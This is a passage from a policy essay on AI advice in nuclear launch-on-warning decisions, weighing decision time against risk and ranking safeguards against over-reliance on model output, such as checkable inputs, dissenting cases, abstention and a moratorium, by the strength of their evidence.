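Blair wanted to end launch on warning altogether. A president who did not have to launch before the warheads landed would no longer face the deadline at minute 17 of Blair's timetable. The Federation's 2025 report more modestly recommends that, before adopting AI, the government check whether a change in doctrine or organisation, or a simpler technology, could provide the same benefit at lower risk.

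Extra time may not by itself make people more sceptical, since the time limit in the Wharton experiment barely changed how often people followed wrong answers. It matters more because other safeguards take time. A president with seven minutes cannot hear a full dissenting case, compare three models and question an analyst about the sensor data.

Waiting carries serious risks. The United States could lose its ICBMs in their silos, and an attack on Washington could kill the president before any order went out. Defenders of the present posture also believe the ability to respond promptly helps deter attacks. These risks apply only to sudden attacks, since leaders in a slow crisis already have time.

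Fast AI analysis saves time, but the workshop's participants warned that it might also encourage leaders to decide sooner, which would speed up the conflict. At the 2026 meeting, one panellist said that the slowness of human communication could help to calm a crisis.

Annett sees speed as an advantage and wants command systems that exercise "human authority at machine speed". But she would vary the human's role with the pace and the danger of escalation, and she credits human approval with keeping escalation under control. Her argument therefore applies better to fast conventional fighting than to a nuclear launch. She also wants to build limits into the software and its displays instead of relying on occasional outside reviews. This is good advice for safeguards such as fixed lists of inputs and reminders, because nobody will stop to look up a rule during a launch conference.

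### Ranking the safeguards by evidence

This ranking, strongest first, reflects how directly researchers have tested each safeguard. It is a judgement, and neighbouring rows could change places.

| Safeguard | Best evidence so far | Use within minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Showing inputs that people can check quickly | Randomised experiments, and the false alarm of June 1980 | Yes, if the list is short |
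| Judging before seeing the advice | Randomised experiments outside the military | For warning officers, hardly for a president |
| Staged failures with feedback | One small nuclear simulation, and experiments with puzzles | Yes, if people remember the training |
| Wording that reflects uncertainty | Experiments with ordinary questions | Yes |
| Instructions against escalation | Simulations with one small model | Yes |
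| A dissenting case | Indirect results from puzzles and conspiracy theories | A sentence or two |
| Several separate models | Arithmetic, and tests of models' consistency | A simple count |
| Benchmarks and team tests | Measured differences between models, but not fewer bad decisions | Before the crisis only |
| Abstention | One experiment, in which it made experts accept more advice | Yes |
| General AI education | Mixed results from surveys | Before the crisis only |
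| Marking model-written text | Mixed results on whether the source matters | A short label |
| Description without recommendation | No direct test | Yes |
| More decision time | One weak test of time limits | It creates the minutes |
| Moratorium, laboratory thresholds and shared standards | Reasoning only | In place beforehand |

The safeguards with the strongest evidence are not necessarily the most important, because some safeguards are easier to test than others. Researchers can test a few hundred volunteers on a maze, but they cannot run a trial of launch posture or of a treaty. A moratorium is near the bottom of the table, yet it would do more than any display to keep a model's arguments out of a launch conference. The two safeguards at the top also depend on people having time to think for themselves, which a president under launch on warning may not have.
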